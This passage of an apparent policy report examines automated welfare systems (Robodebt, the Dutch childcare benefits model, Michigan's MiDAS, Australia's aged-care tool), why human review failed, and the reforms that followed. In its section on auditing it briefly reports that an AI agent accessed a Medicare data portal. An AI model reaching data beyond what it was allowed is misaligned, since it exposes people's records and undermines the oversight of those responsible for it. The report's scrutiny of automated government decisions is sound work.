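The five groups belong to a panel that DEWR consults about the framework. They said the department had not shown how its new processes would prevent unfair and unlawful decisions, and had not answered their questions about legality. The Antipoverty Centre's *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026) added that the restarted rules allow cancellation without human oversight. Duggan's August update had promised human involvement only for the penalties still on hold.

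The groups also objected that the Digital Protections Framework was not in force. DEWR had consulted the public on a new draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses when the cancellations resumed, according to its *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework*. By then, more than four years had passed since parliament required the Digital Protections Framework.

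## Why human review did not stop wrong decisions

Most of these schemes had officials working between the software and the recipient. In human review, an official checks a system's output before or after it takes effect. Agencies tend to cite this review, as HMRC did when it said that staff had made each decision to stop a family's child benefit.

Human review failed for a different reason in each system. Robodebt removed most of the checking that officers used to do. Dutch caseworkers opened files without knowing why the model had picked them. Assessors in Australia's aged-care system can see that a result is wrong but have no power to change it. This failure is the hardest to notice from outside, because a qualified person has met the applicant and filled in the form.

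### What Robodebt officers stopped doing

Before Robodebt, a mismatch between tax and benefit records only started an inquiry. A compliance officer then checked the file for anything that might explain the mismatch, according to the passage of Holmes's report on barnoldlaw. Under Robodebt, the mismatch was enough to raise a debt unless the recipient could explain it.

In 2015, early in the scheme, staff still processed cases by hand, but they already used averaging. Services Australia lists this stage as "PAYG Manual Intervention" (PAYG, or pay as you go, is the Australian system for withholding tax from wages).

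The department stopped having officers check whether someone had been overpaid, and only later removed the officers from the process. In between, they applied a rule that presumed an overpayment. Colleen Taylor, the compliance officer who challenged the head of the department in January 2017, objected that staff had to ignore evidence that no debt existed. She had the information and experience to see the mistake, but her instructions did not let her act on it.

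Managers judged the work by completed reviews and money saved, and an officer who stopped to call an employer would have completed fewer reviews and probably found fewer debts. Hiring more officers without changing their instructions would have slowed the process but produced the same debts.

### What Dutch caseworkers knew

Caseworkers at the Dutch benefits department checked by hand every application that the risk model selected, but they did not know why the model had selected it. If the figure of 100 applications a month that one employee gave is right, they should have had time to check them properly.

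Hiding the score was defensible, but a caseworker can use the reason for a flag without seeing the score. If the caseworker knows that the model flagged a claim because of the distance between the parent's home and the childcare, they can check that one fact, and a parent who has just moved can clear it up in a phone call. Without a reason, the caseworker has to check everything, and the more papers a parent must send in, the more likely one of them is to have a gap.

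Under the all-or-nothing rule, a parent who had paid 99 per cent of the childcare costs could still have to repay the whole year's allowance. A caseworker who thought this absurd had no hardship clause to rely on, and better information about the model would not have changed that.

Because caseworkers were involved, the EU's restrictions on fully automated decisions did not apply to the model. Parents therefore lost that protection, and the caseworkers who checked their cases could not tell them why they were under suspicion.

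### The Michigan comparison

The closest thing to a comparison between decisions with and without human involvement comes from Michigan. In a first review in 2016, the state re-examined 22,427 of the 53,633 flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of those, which is the source of its 93 per cent error rate, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

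The agency then turned to cases that the computer had flagged but that staff had also worked on. By May 2017 it had reversed 6,872 of the 14,454 it had reviewed, or 47.5 per cent, as the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported. Both figures were interim results. The completed review appeared that August in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

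| | Decided by software alone | Referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Interim result | 93% of 22,427 reversed | 47.5% of 14,454 reversed |
| Fraud findings in the completed review | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Number reversed (calculated) | about 34,200 | about 9,900 |

In total, the state reversed about 44,100 of 62,784 findings, or 70 per cent. This is the best available figure for MiDAS as a whole, lower than the 93 per cent cited in most accounts. The figure excludes 4,955 cases that people had already resolved through appeals. By then the agency was refunding more than US$20.8 million, about four times what it had repaid by the end of 2016.

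When the agency reversed a finding, it no longer alleged fraud, but the person might still owe money. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency said that most people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. That may be true of the fully automated cases. It is harder to reconcile with the May figures for cases with staff involvement, because in most of those reversals the agency could not show that the person had earned anything in the weeks they claimed for.

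The error rate was about half as high in the second group, where humans were involved. Their involvement may not explain the whole difference, because cases were not assigned to investigators at random. Cases in the second group had included contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), whereas MiDAS found people guilty automatically if they did not reply. The fully automated group therefore probably contained more people who had never seen the questionnaire. The agency may also have referred cases to investigators when the evidence looked stronger or the claim was more complicated.

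The comparison has another weakness. The review covered only people who received a fraud penalty, so its figures exclude cases where human review worked and an investigator dropped the accusation.

Two extreme cases show how much this matters. Suppose that 85 of every 100 cases referred to investigators were wrong, the same share as in the automated group, and that investigators never dropped a correct accusation. For 44 per cent of the remaining findings to be wrong, about 12 wrong ones must have survived alongside the 15 correct ones:

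12 / (12 + 15) ≈ 0.44

We cannot tell from the published 44 per cent how many errors the investigators caught. They could have caught 73 errors if 85 of every 100 referred cases were wrong to begin with, or none if only 44 were wrong. The figure is also consistent with anything in between.

The agency's own breakdown gives better evidence about why the investigators' findings were wrong. In 72 per cent of the reversals up to May 2017, the agency had averaged a worker's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that the person had worked while claiming. This establishes that Michigan used income averaging on a large scale. Those reversals made up about 4,950 of the 14,454 findings reviewed. The agency also reversed about 1,900 of the remaining 9,500, or 20 per cent.

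Staff and software both treated averaged wages as proof of fraud, and this rule was the largest single source of error. An investigator who believed it would confirm the computer's result even after an hour of careful work. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice, and the agency then reversed these cases unless an employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, which employers were often reluctant to do. Some of the people cleared this way may have worked while claiming benefits, but the agency could not prove it.

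The other reversals seem to have resulted from poor information. In 15 per cent, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5 per cent, the relevant information had arrived after the original decision and was already in the file.

Staff had trouble finding documents even when they looked. In May 2014, CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm monitoring the project for the state, reported that the agency had assigned two staff members to earned-income cases carried over from the old mainframe. The original documents for these cases were often no longer available, according to the reports, which the Detroit Free Press obtained and Government Technology described. By September, old cases made up a third of the agency's workload. In July 2014, administrative law judge Nancy Bondar dismissed one accusation because MiDAS could not read the information the agency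 had collected. Bondar could see the claimant's own copies, which many investigators presumably could not.

### Australia's aged-care assessment tool

In Australia's aged-care system, the reviewer is well informed but powerless. To get government-funded help at home, an older person meets an assessor, often a nurse or another health professional, who records the person's needs in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the funding classification under a programme called Support at Home, and another sets the person's priority for receiving it. The classification algorithm applies fixed rules, according to the national auditor's overview, ANAO's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. The scheme provides care rather than pursuing debts, but an assessment that is too low can leave someone without help to wash or eat.

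The department tested the tool's questions in 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments in three months. It hired the consulting firm Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were good enough to build a classification system. In its report, released with the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), the firm mainly considered a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. The report's scope excluded whether the algorithm would work well enough to replace the human decision-maker. The firm also thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine anyone's funding.

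On 31 October 2025, the day before Support at Home began, the department sent out a new edition of the assessors' manual. The new edition limited overrides to a few situations, such as end-of-life care, short-term restorative care and moves into residential care. Assessors were not to use an override to change someone's ongoing level of home support, for example from level 3 to level 4.

HelloCare (2026), an aged-care news site, wrote that assessors had been told they would be able to override the tool, but that this ability was "quietly removed" without any announcement. The department did tell assessment organisations, but it gave them a day's notice and presented the change as a clarification. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the result a betrayal of what the group had intended.

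In law, an official called an assessment delegate still decides each person's classification. But the Aged Care Act requires the delegate to follow the method in the rules, which is the algorithm, so the delegate's approval adds very little. The job-seeker penalties were similar, because software cancelled a payment as soon as an officer recorded a failure without an excuse, but in aged care the law itself leaves the official no choice.

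When people complained about wrong results, the department blamed the assessors' data entry. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* and the independent MP Monique Ryan both objected that the department was holding assessors responsible for results it had forbidden them to correct.

The department had a point about the data, since the algorithm can only use what assessors enter. During the first half of the 2023 trial, assessors hardly used the tests of memory and thinking until the department reminded them. In *Clinical staff leaving Single Assessment System jobs as in-person assessments abandoned* (Egan, 2026), two experienced assessors who had left their jobs described poor training, cut corners and unrealistic numbers of assessments. But these problems are good reasons to let someone correct the result. An assessor who is not allowed to correct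 it can help only by going back and changing the answers until the algorithm gives the right level. If many assessors do this, the department will lose the accurate data that its algorithm depends on.

Critics give too little weight to the case for restricting overrides. Aged-care money is limited, and an assessor visiting someone at home will naturally want to give that person more. If every assessor may raise the level, people with the same needs will get different amounts depending on who assesses them, and the most persuasive families will probably do best. The department defended the algorithm on grounds of consistency. However, it could have allowed overrides, required a written reason for each, and had a second assessor examine a random sample. It would then have learned whether assessors were too generous or the algorithm was too strict, which it does not learn under a ban.

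The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on the tool on 26 October 2026 and concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that assessors had no legal authority to replace a result they judged clinically inappropriate, and that public information did not properly explain how the answers produced the result. The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

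The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's results were correct or count how often people got the wrong one. The department's evidence, which included the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, did not settle this either. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier law. *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*, an article in Open Forum, warns that the tool combines 11 separate clinical instruments, whose errors add up, and that no study has measured how well the combined result predicts the services people need. The error rate is therefore unknown, and because assessors cannot override the tool, nobody counts how often they disagree with it.

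Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that about 800 people had asked for a review by late March 2026. Like any appeal figure, this is a poor measure of how many results were wrong. Aged Care Guide reported that in June the government created a separate priority route for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly underrated the urgency of their cases. Any assessor who had met such a patient could have told the department about this problem, and presumably several did.

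The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. A Senate committee went further in an interim report in late November 2026, calling for immediate changes to the law so that assessors can override the algorithm (Yesil, 2026, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*).

### Experiments on automation bias

The usual explanation for why human review fails is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a system's output without enough checking. The experimental evidence for this explanation is mixed. Healthed makes a similar argument about aged care, saying that people defer to algorithms because they look neutral.

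Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, published in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants received a prediction and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Automation bias should have led them to follow the algorithm more often than the expert, but they did not do so in the first experiment (605 people), the second (904 people) or the third (1,345 civil servants).

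The second experiment found a different bias, in which people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this bias. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suspected that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, civil servants tested later might show the bias.

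These studies did not find a difference between how people respond to advice from an algorithm and advice from an expert. This does not show that people check advice well, because someone who accepts everything from both sources would also show no difference.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested directly whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In the experiment, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Welfare officials may behave differently from these personnel and banking staff, but officials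 with savings targets are under similar pressure.

Real caseworkers have done better in at least one study. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova examined a child-protection hotline in the United States whose software had displayed some wrong risk scores because of a technical fault. Staff, who could also see other information about the family, were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

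This suggests that the welfare schemes could have failed without automation bias. Taylor did not trust Robodebt's debts, and aged-care assessors describe themselves as "handcuffed", which implies that they doubt the results too. Training staff to be more sceptical of computers would have helped little in either case. Such training might have helped in Michigan, but only if it had covered the averaging rule.

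The experiments also leave out much of what makes reviewing difficult. Participants typically judge a few cases with all the facts on one page. A reviewer who has confirmed 500 correct results in a row may read the next one less carefully, and a short experiment cannot measure that.

### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose an agency sends out 20,000 notices a week and wants an official to check each one first. With a working week of 37.5 hours, the number of full-time reviewers it needs is

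notices per week × minutes per notice / (60 × 37.5)

At ten minutes each, the agency needs about 90 people (200,000 / 2,250). At two hours each, it needs about 1,070 (2,400,000 / 2,250). If leave, training and meetings take up a fifth of their time, those figures rise to about 110 and 1,330.

In ten minutes, a reviewer can confirm that the name, dates and arithmetic match the agency's records. In Robodebt the arithmetic was usually correct. To find out whether someone had worked in a particular fortnight, an officer had to read the file, call the recipient and perhaps write to an employer, which may take more than two hours. If an agency budgets for 90 reviewers, they will therefore only have time to confirm that the software worked as its programmers intended.

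Before Robodebt, Australian officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year. If each review took two hours, this would have required about 24 people working 45 weeks a year. The department later carried out 681,292 reviews in one of Robodebt's programmes, according to a footnote in the Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. At two hours each, those reviews would have required about 800 person-years.

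Michigan's unemployment agency opened 2.1 million fraud investigations between January 2020 and early December 2022, during the pandemic surge in claims, according to a state audit reported by Michigan Capitol Confidential, a news service of the Mackinac Center think tank. At two hours each, these would have occupied about 850 full-time staff throughout. The agency had closed nearly three-quarters of them by the end of that period, partly with the help of rules in MiDAS.

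Careful review is expensive, but governments can sometimes afford it. If an officer's time costs A$80 an hour including overheads, a two-hour review costs A$160, or about 8 per cent of the roughly A$1,970 that the Australian government collected from each person who paid an averaged debt. Many reviews would have found no debt, so the cost per genuine debt would have been higher, and the department could not have adopted careful review and kept its savings estimate.

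An agency that cannot review every notice can still check a random sample to find out whether it should stop sending them. Carefully reviewing 400 notices at two hours each takes 800 hours, or about one week for 21 people. This would not help people outside the sample, but it would have exposed the error rates of Robodebt and MiDAS within the first month.

### What a reviewer needs

A useful review depends on information, time, authority, incentive and independence, and a shortage of any one of them can undo the rest. Suppose 80 per cent of wrong cases reach a reviewer who has the facts. In 80 per cent of those the reviewer has time to read them, in 80 per cent of those has the power to change the result, and so on through all five. The share of errors that the agency corrects is then

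0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Two-thirds of the errors get through even when each condition for effective review is mostly met. If reviewers have no authority to change a decision, they can't stop any errors. Aged-care assessors have almost no such authority when they disagree with a home-support level.

Reviewers need information that the software did not use. A Robodebt officer who saw only the annual income and the average calculated from it could only repeat the calculation, while a payslip could have disproved the debt. Reviewers also need to know why a case was flagged, so that they can ask the person a specific question. They then need time to wait for the answer, because an employer may take weeks to find an old payroll record. The staffing calculation does not include this wait.

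If the same mistake turns up in file after file, someone needs the authority to suspend the method as well as correct each case. In these schemes, frontline staff could only report the problem to managers who had promised savings. When every correction needs a supervisor's signature, as at the American hotline, staff can still disagree, but a busy office will probably make fewer corrections than it should.

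Reviewers' incentives are harder to fix because agencies rarely write them down. Reviewers may have to explain themselves later if they clear a fraudster, but they usually hear nothing after confirming a false debt unless the person appeals. Judging reviewers by how many files they complete makes this worse. An agency could instead mix old cases with known correct outcomes into their work and record how many mistakes each reviewer finds. The results would also show whether the review works at all, which neither Michigan's figures nor Australia's can show.

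Reviewers' independence matters most when the rule itself is wrong. Dutch managers could move staff out of the unit that handled objections when they needed more people for extra checks, so parents' complaints waited while the department pursued its own savings target. In Michigan, the investigators worked for the same agency that used the software, and they relied on the same averaged wages. The agency cleared the people it had accused only after the federal Department of Labor disallowed the practice.

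## Which safeguards were recommended and what governments have done

Reviewers inside an agency may follow the same mistaken rules as its software, so the inquiries also recommended new laws and outside supervision. Since 2023 the Australian government has changed many internal procedures, but it has not yet produced the general law on automated decisions it promised.

In the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), the government accepted 56 of Catherine Holmes's 57 recommendations, some only in principle. It treated the other as a "closing observation" and rejected it. Holmes had recommended that parliament repeal the rule exempting cabinet documents from freedom of information requests. The government argued that ministers need to disagree freely in private. Cabinet confidentiality had also covered the misleading Robodebt proposal of 2015.

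### The two recommendations on automation

In recommendation 17.1, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme proposed that the Commonwealth "consider legislative reform to introduce a consistent legal framework" for automation in government services. Wherever an agency uses automated decision-making, three conditions should apply:

- The people affected have a clear path to seek review.
- Departmental websites disclose the automation and explain in plain language how the process works.
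- Business rules and algorithms are available for independent experts to examine.

In recommendation 17.2, Holmes proposed that the Commonwealth consider setting up a body, or expanding an existing one, with the power to monitor and audit automated decision-making. The audits would cover each system's technical aspects and its effects on fairness, bias and ease of use.

The government accepted both recommendations, but Holmes had asked it only to consider a law and an auditor, so it did not commit to creating either. Holmes attached no such qualification to the three conditions, and Carney argues that this was deliberate.

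The Attorney-General's Department published a consultation paper in November 2024 and took comments until mid-January 2025. Officials spoke with 46 organisations and received more than 40 formal submissions. Carney criticises the paper for not addressing who would monitor and enforce the new rules, which is the subject of recommendation 17.2. He has also heard that the work then stalled in committees, partly over this question.

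In April 2026 the Australian Government (2026) told parliament that it was still developing a legislative framework that would cover simple software as well as AI. Three months later, six ministers announced the framework again. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, pointed out that the royal commission had recommended it in July 2023.

The July announcement also made it less clear whether the framework would be a law. Rowland, Wells and colleagues promised in *AI Consumer safety priorities* to "legislate" a duty of care for AI companies but only to "develop" a framework for federal agencies. The Nightly's *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules* reported that industry minister Tim Ayres spoke of a clear code of practice for the public service.

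| Part of the recommendations | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Consistent legal framework | Still in development at the July 2026 announcement |
| Clear path to review | New tribunal since 2024, but people can't challenge many automated steps separately |
| Notice and explanation on websites | Limited duty under privacy law from 10 December 2026 |
| Rules and algorithms open to experts | No general duty |
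| Body to monitor and audit | None with this specific role |

### Legal authority and discretion

Agencies that want a new law already have more specific instructions from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's bills. Under its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), software may make a decision under legislation only if the legislation expressly allows it. The law must also name a responsible person by position, usually a minister or the head of an agency.

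Decisions that call for discretion or judgement need more care. OPC's examples include whether to start an investigation and whether someone has made reasonable efforts. An agency that wants to automate such a decision should first get advice from the Attorney-General's Department. Parliamentary committees will also check whether the software might apply fixed criteria to cases that officials should decide individually.

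This guidance might have prevented the unlawful job-seeker cancellations. Agencies should now consider how computers will be used in any administrative decision that a bill affects, so someone would probably have had to describe the software when the law's wording changed from "must" to "may". But the guidance is not official policy, and it does not require agencies to recheck software already running under older laws. Naming a department head gives a court or parliament someone to question, but a department head cannot check 20,000 notices a week.

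To make cabinet proposals harder to misstate, Holmes also recommended that each one include a statement of whether it needs a change in the law, and that any legal advice on that point go with it to ministers. Under such a rule, the 2014 advice against averaging would have had to accompany the Robodebt proposal. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, the government has since carried out the recommendations on the budget process.

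### Notice and explanation

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies which kinds of decisions they substantially automate and which kinds of personal information they use. In May 2026, the privacy regulator was still collecting views on how to explain the duty (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*).

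A Robodebt recipient could have learned from such a policy that the department used tax data to raise debts, but not that it divided a year's income by 26. In 2023 the government said people would also have a right to ask for meaningful information about how these decisions are made, but by April 2026 it was only "considering" that right.

Secrecy about Robodebt's method hindered even the lawyers who challenged it. Carney writes that neither Victoria Legal Aid's solicitors nor their barrister, Peter Hanks, knew the full details of the method during the two Federal Court cases. Carney proposes letting people obtain a system's code on request, and having the government build its own software if suppliers refuse to disclose theirs.

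Publishing how a fraud model selects cases could help people avoid detection. That is a weak reason to withhold a formula like Robodebt's, which calculated debts, but a stronger reason to withhold the details of risk scoring. An agency could show those details to independent experts without publishing them. The wording of Recommendation 17.1 seems to allow this, though Carney wants full transparency for welfare systems.

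### Who would audit the systems

Australia's AI Safety Institute, which has A$29.8 million in funding over four years, tests advanced AI models but is not a regulator. The government has proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. Robodebt did not use AI, so a regulator that dealt only with AI would have had no power over it.

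Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 that would give the auditing role to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. According to the machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to assess risks before automating, explain automated decisions to the people affected, and list their systems in a public register. The bill would also generally bar agencies from automating discretionary judgements and require that staff be able to override high-risk systems. OPAX records no progress on the bill since it was introduced.

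Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) argues that the government has been fixing one broken system at a time, after complaints accumulate. Her main example is the aged-care tool, because ministers acted on it only under pressure from the Senate and their remedy applied to no other agency. She also cites a survey in which nearly 80 per cent of respondents wanted mandatory rules, but it covered only people in her own electorate who chose to take part in a consultation.

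The stronger argument for a statute is that a government can quietly drop a policy, as appears to have happened with the promised right to information. But a statute needs deadlines and someone to enforce it, as the long delay to the Digital Protections Framework for job-seeker penalties showed.

The ban on unlawful automation in Chaney's bill would probably not have stopped Robodebt, because the scheme was already unlawful and officials had persuaded themselves or others that it was lawful. The Ombudsman's audits would have had a better chance if the auditors had compared the debts with payslips and checked whether the method was lawful.

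### Legal advice and reports of errors

Holmes wanted the government's own law firm, the Australian Government Solicitor, to help choose the chief lawyers of the two welfare departments, which would make those lawyers less dependent on the executives they advise. She also recommended that the departments tell each other about legal advice on shared work.

The government began to address abandoned drafts of legal advice before Holmes reported. In May 2023 the head of the Attorney-General's Department told legal teams across the public service that officials may not ignore advice because it is a draft, or leave it unfinished because it is unwelcome. The next year, lawyers took six months to finalise their draft advice on the job-seeker cancellations, twice the limit Holmes had proposed for the welfare departments.

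Several changes should make it easier for warnings from outside an agency to have an effect:

- A law passed in 2025 requires agency heads and staff to assist the Ombudsman's investigations, and gives the Ombudsman more access to records.
- The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in 2024, can publish important welfare rulings.
- The tribunal's president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems that show up in its cases.
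- The Administrative Review Council, an advisory body that the government revived in 2024, can inquire into such problems and publishes what agencies did about them.

By the end of July 2025 the new tribunal had published 104 social security decisions. It had finalised 4,358 social security cases by the end of June, so it published roughly one in 40. That may be enough if it chose the cases that raise new legal questions, since most do not. But second-tier hearings in social security cases are no longer public, so outsiders depend on what the tribunal chooses to publish.

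None of the 57 recommendations would require an agency that discovers its own mistake to tell the people affected promptly that it may have treated them unlawfully. The employment department, for instance, waited more than seven months after pausing its job-seeker cancellations before telling a Senate committee about them.

### Debts and time limits

Holmes recommended that Services Australia consider each person's circumstances before it starts collecting a debt, and generally stop collecting while the person is disputing it. Stopping collection would have helped people who borrowed money to pay a debt they were still contesting. The agency has since written new debt principles, according to the Australian Government's *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage*.

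She also wanted parliament to restore the six-year limit on court action to recover welfare debts, which it had abolished in 2016. The government accepted this only in principle and said it would look at debt rules as a whole. The limit had still not been restored when the Australian Greens complained in *Robodebt architects get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues*. It would have done little against Robodebt at the start, because the scheme's early reviews went back only about five years, but it would stop an agency from pursuing much older debts.

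### What happened to the officials

Holmes's sealed chapter has now been released. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*, the chapter recommended that bodies including the federal police, the National Anti-Corruption Commission and the public service regulator investigate individuals, and all of these investigations are complete.

The public service inquiry found in September 2024 that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times. It named two former department heads, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon. Officials who have left can't be demoted or have their pay cut, and Holmes recommended changing the law to allow formal disciplinary declarations against them.

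The anti-corruption inquiry began in April 2025, almost two years after Holmes referred six people to the commission. It heard from more than 40 witnesses and reported on 11 March 2026. It made findings of corrupt conduct against only two people, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson.

The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because a criminal court could not use their key admissions, and there was too little other evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Making such admissions inadmissible encourages witnesses to talk to an inquiry, but it can leave prosecutors with a weak case. The commission made no recommendations because it thought the reforms already in place should prevent the same kind of corruption, which is a reasonable judgement that nobody has tested.

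### Dutch, American and European rules

The Dutch parliament added a hardship clause to the benefits law in 2020, which removed one of the main obstacles to sensible decisions. The government opened a national algorithm register in December 2022. A register lets outsiders find out that a system exists, but what agencies write about their own models can be unreliable, as Amsterdam's outdated entry for Smart Check shows.

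Since 2015, the US federal government has instructed states in guidance to verify a computer match independently, and to let the claimant respond, before cutting unemployment benefits. Michigan law now also requires an employee to examine the facts before the agency finds fraud. Michigan's own review suggests that this is not enough, because many of the findings that involved an investigator were also wrong, mostly due to averaged wages. The federal ban on treating such averages as proof therefore probably matters more than the requirement for human review.

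European data protection law entitles people to be told when an organisation has made a fully automated decision about them. The EU's AI Act goes further by classing AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess eligibility for benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. Suppliers must use suitable data, keep records and allow for human oversight, and authorities must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. People can ask for an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them to December 2027.

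The Act would probably have covered the Dutch risk model, which learned from data, but not Robodebt, because the Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Carney cites the legal scholar Maarten Bouwmeester, who criticises the EU's approach for missing important automated systems of this kind.

### Carney's case for structural change

Carney thinks the Australian reforms have restored adequate ways to correct individual cases but do little about the reasons governments build schemes like Robodebt. He tests this with a thought experiment in which a future government introduces a lawful version.

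The people affected might not find out how the scheme worked, and few would seek a review. Carney estimates that only about one Robodebt decision in 2,000 reached the tribunal. At 20,000 debts a week, that is

20,000 / 2,000 = 10 cases a week

The tribunal might correct all ten and refer the problem to ministers, who could ignore it because they wanted the savings. The courts then forced the government to act on Robodebt, but on a point of law. If parliament had authorised averaging, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato could not have made that argument, however inaccurate their debts were.

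For years, Services Australia misapplied the law on earnings when the fortnight someone worked overlapped two payment fortnights, which produced at least 100,000 wrong payments. In 2025 parliament changed the law retrospectively and set up a compensation scheme that Carney calls arbitrary. The Greens put the debts involved at more than A$4 billion. The change supports Carney's point that a right to challenge an unlawful decision is worth less when the government can change the law, though there may have been good reasons for it, since recalculating old payments would have been slow and might have left some people worse off.

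The case is also why Carney objects to rules that depend on how risky a system seems. An error of a few dollars a fortnight looks minor, so an agency might put the software in a low-risk category with few safeguards, even though the error affects a vast number of people for years. He would have regulators look at the total harm instead.

Carney relies on research by Jacob Priergaard to explain the causes. A department that delivers benefits but can't change welfare policy can offer savings mainly by making its services cheaper or finding more debts. Budget secrecy then rules out consulting the public in advance. Carney therefore suggests launching large automated schemes as trials, with the finance department accepting beforehand that the savings may shrink. He also wants a regulator that has enforcement powers and looks for harm without waiting for complaints.

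The trial is the more convincing proposal because it would weaken the commitment to a savings figure that made Robodebt so hard to stop. A regulator would depend on the government it oversees for its money and powers. Carney points out that the Ombudsman had strong powers in 2017 and did not use them. A legal duty to test a random sample of decisions every year would make it harder for a cautious regulator to ignore problems.

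### Evidence of effect

Most of the available figures count reforms rather than correct decisions. Dreyfus, Gallagher and Shorten reported in *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms* that the government had fully implemented 28 recommendations within a year. Services Australia hired outside assessors to oversee its share of the work. The assessors can confirm that a new procedure exists, but its existence doesn't show that fewer people receive false debts.

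The evidence is better for getting the right information before acting. HMRC, for example, restored thousands of wrongly suspended child benefit payments after searching its own payroll records. In Australia, most employers now report wages to the tax office each time they pay staff, and Services Australia uses those reports to fill in recipients' income in advance. This removes much of the need to guess when someone earned their money, although a wrong payroll entry can still produce a wrong debt.

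Nobody yet knows how much the Australian change has reduced errors overall. An agency could find out by checking a random sample of its debts each year and publishing the error rate, but none of the royal commission's recommendations would require it to.

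## Which findings apply to more capable AI in public administration

The inquiries examined fixed formulas, if-then rules and fairly simple statistical models. Benefit agencies have since begun adding language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can read and write documents.

### What benefit agencies use now

Most automation in Australia's benefit system still follows rules that people wrote. In October 2024, Services Australia had more than 600 automated processes, and about 95 per cent of its automation was rules-based, according to its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-27* (2025). The agency was experimenting with chatbots and other uses of language models, and promised to build in "off" switches. Some of its software already logs into applications and copies data between them as a clerk would. An AI agent, a model that plans and carries out a series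 of steps by itself, could do the same job without anyone writing down the steps first.

Services Australia does not use AI to process claims, according to its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*, last updated in October 2025. It does use automation and AI in compliance and fraud detection, where a human makes the final decision. iTnews' *Services Australia describes fraud, debt-related machine learning use cases* described the machine learning projects as a "long, long way" from being ready for real cases.

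Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had one machine-learning model in use in 2025 and four in development and testing, according to the National Audit Office (NAO) report *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). The model in use, for Universal Credit advances, had saved an estimated £4.4 million since May 2022, according to the NAO's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. DWP overpaid an estimated £9.5 billion in 2024–25 alone, so machine learning has barely affected the total so far.

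In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a member of parliament, asked DWP how many claims such models had referred for investigation and how the results differed between protected groups. DWP replied that it did not use AI or machine learning to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures, according to the UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). Four weeks later, International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing an AI model to choose claims for review, with staff making all decisions. Both statements can be true, because a review is not a fraud investigation. But a claimant whose claim the model chooses still has to go through a review, and Spencer's question about protected groups applies to reviews too.

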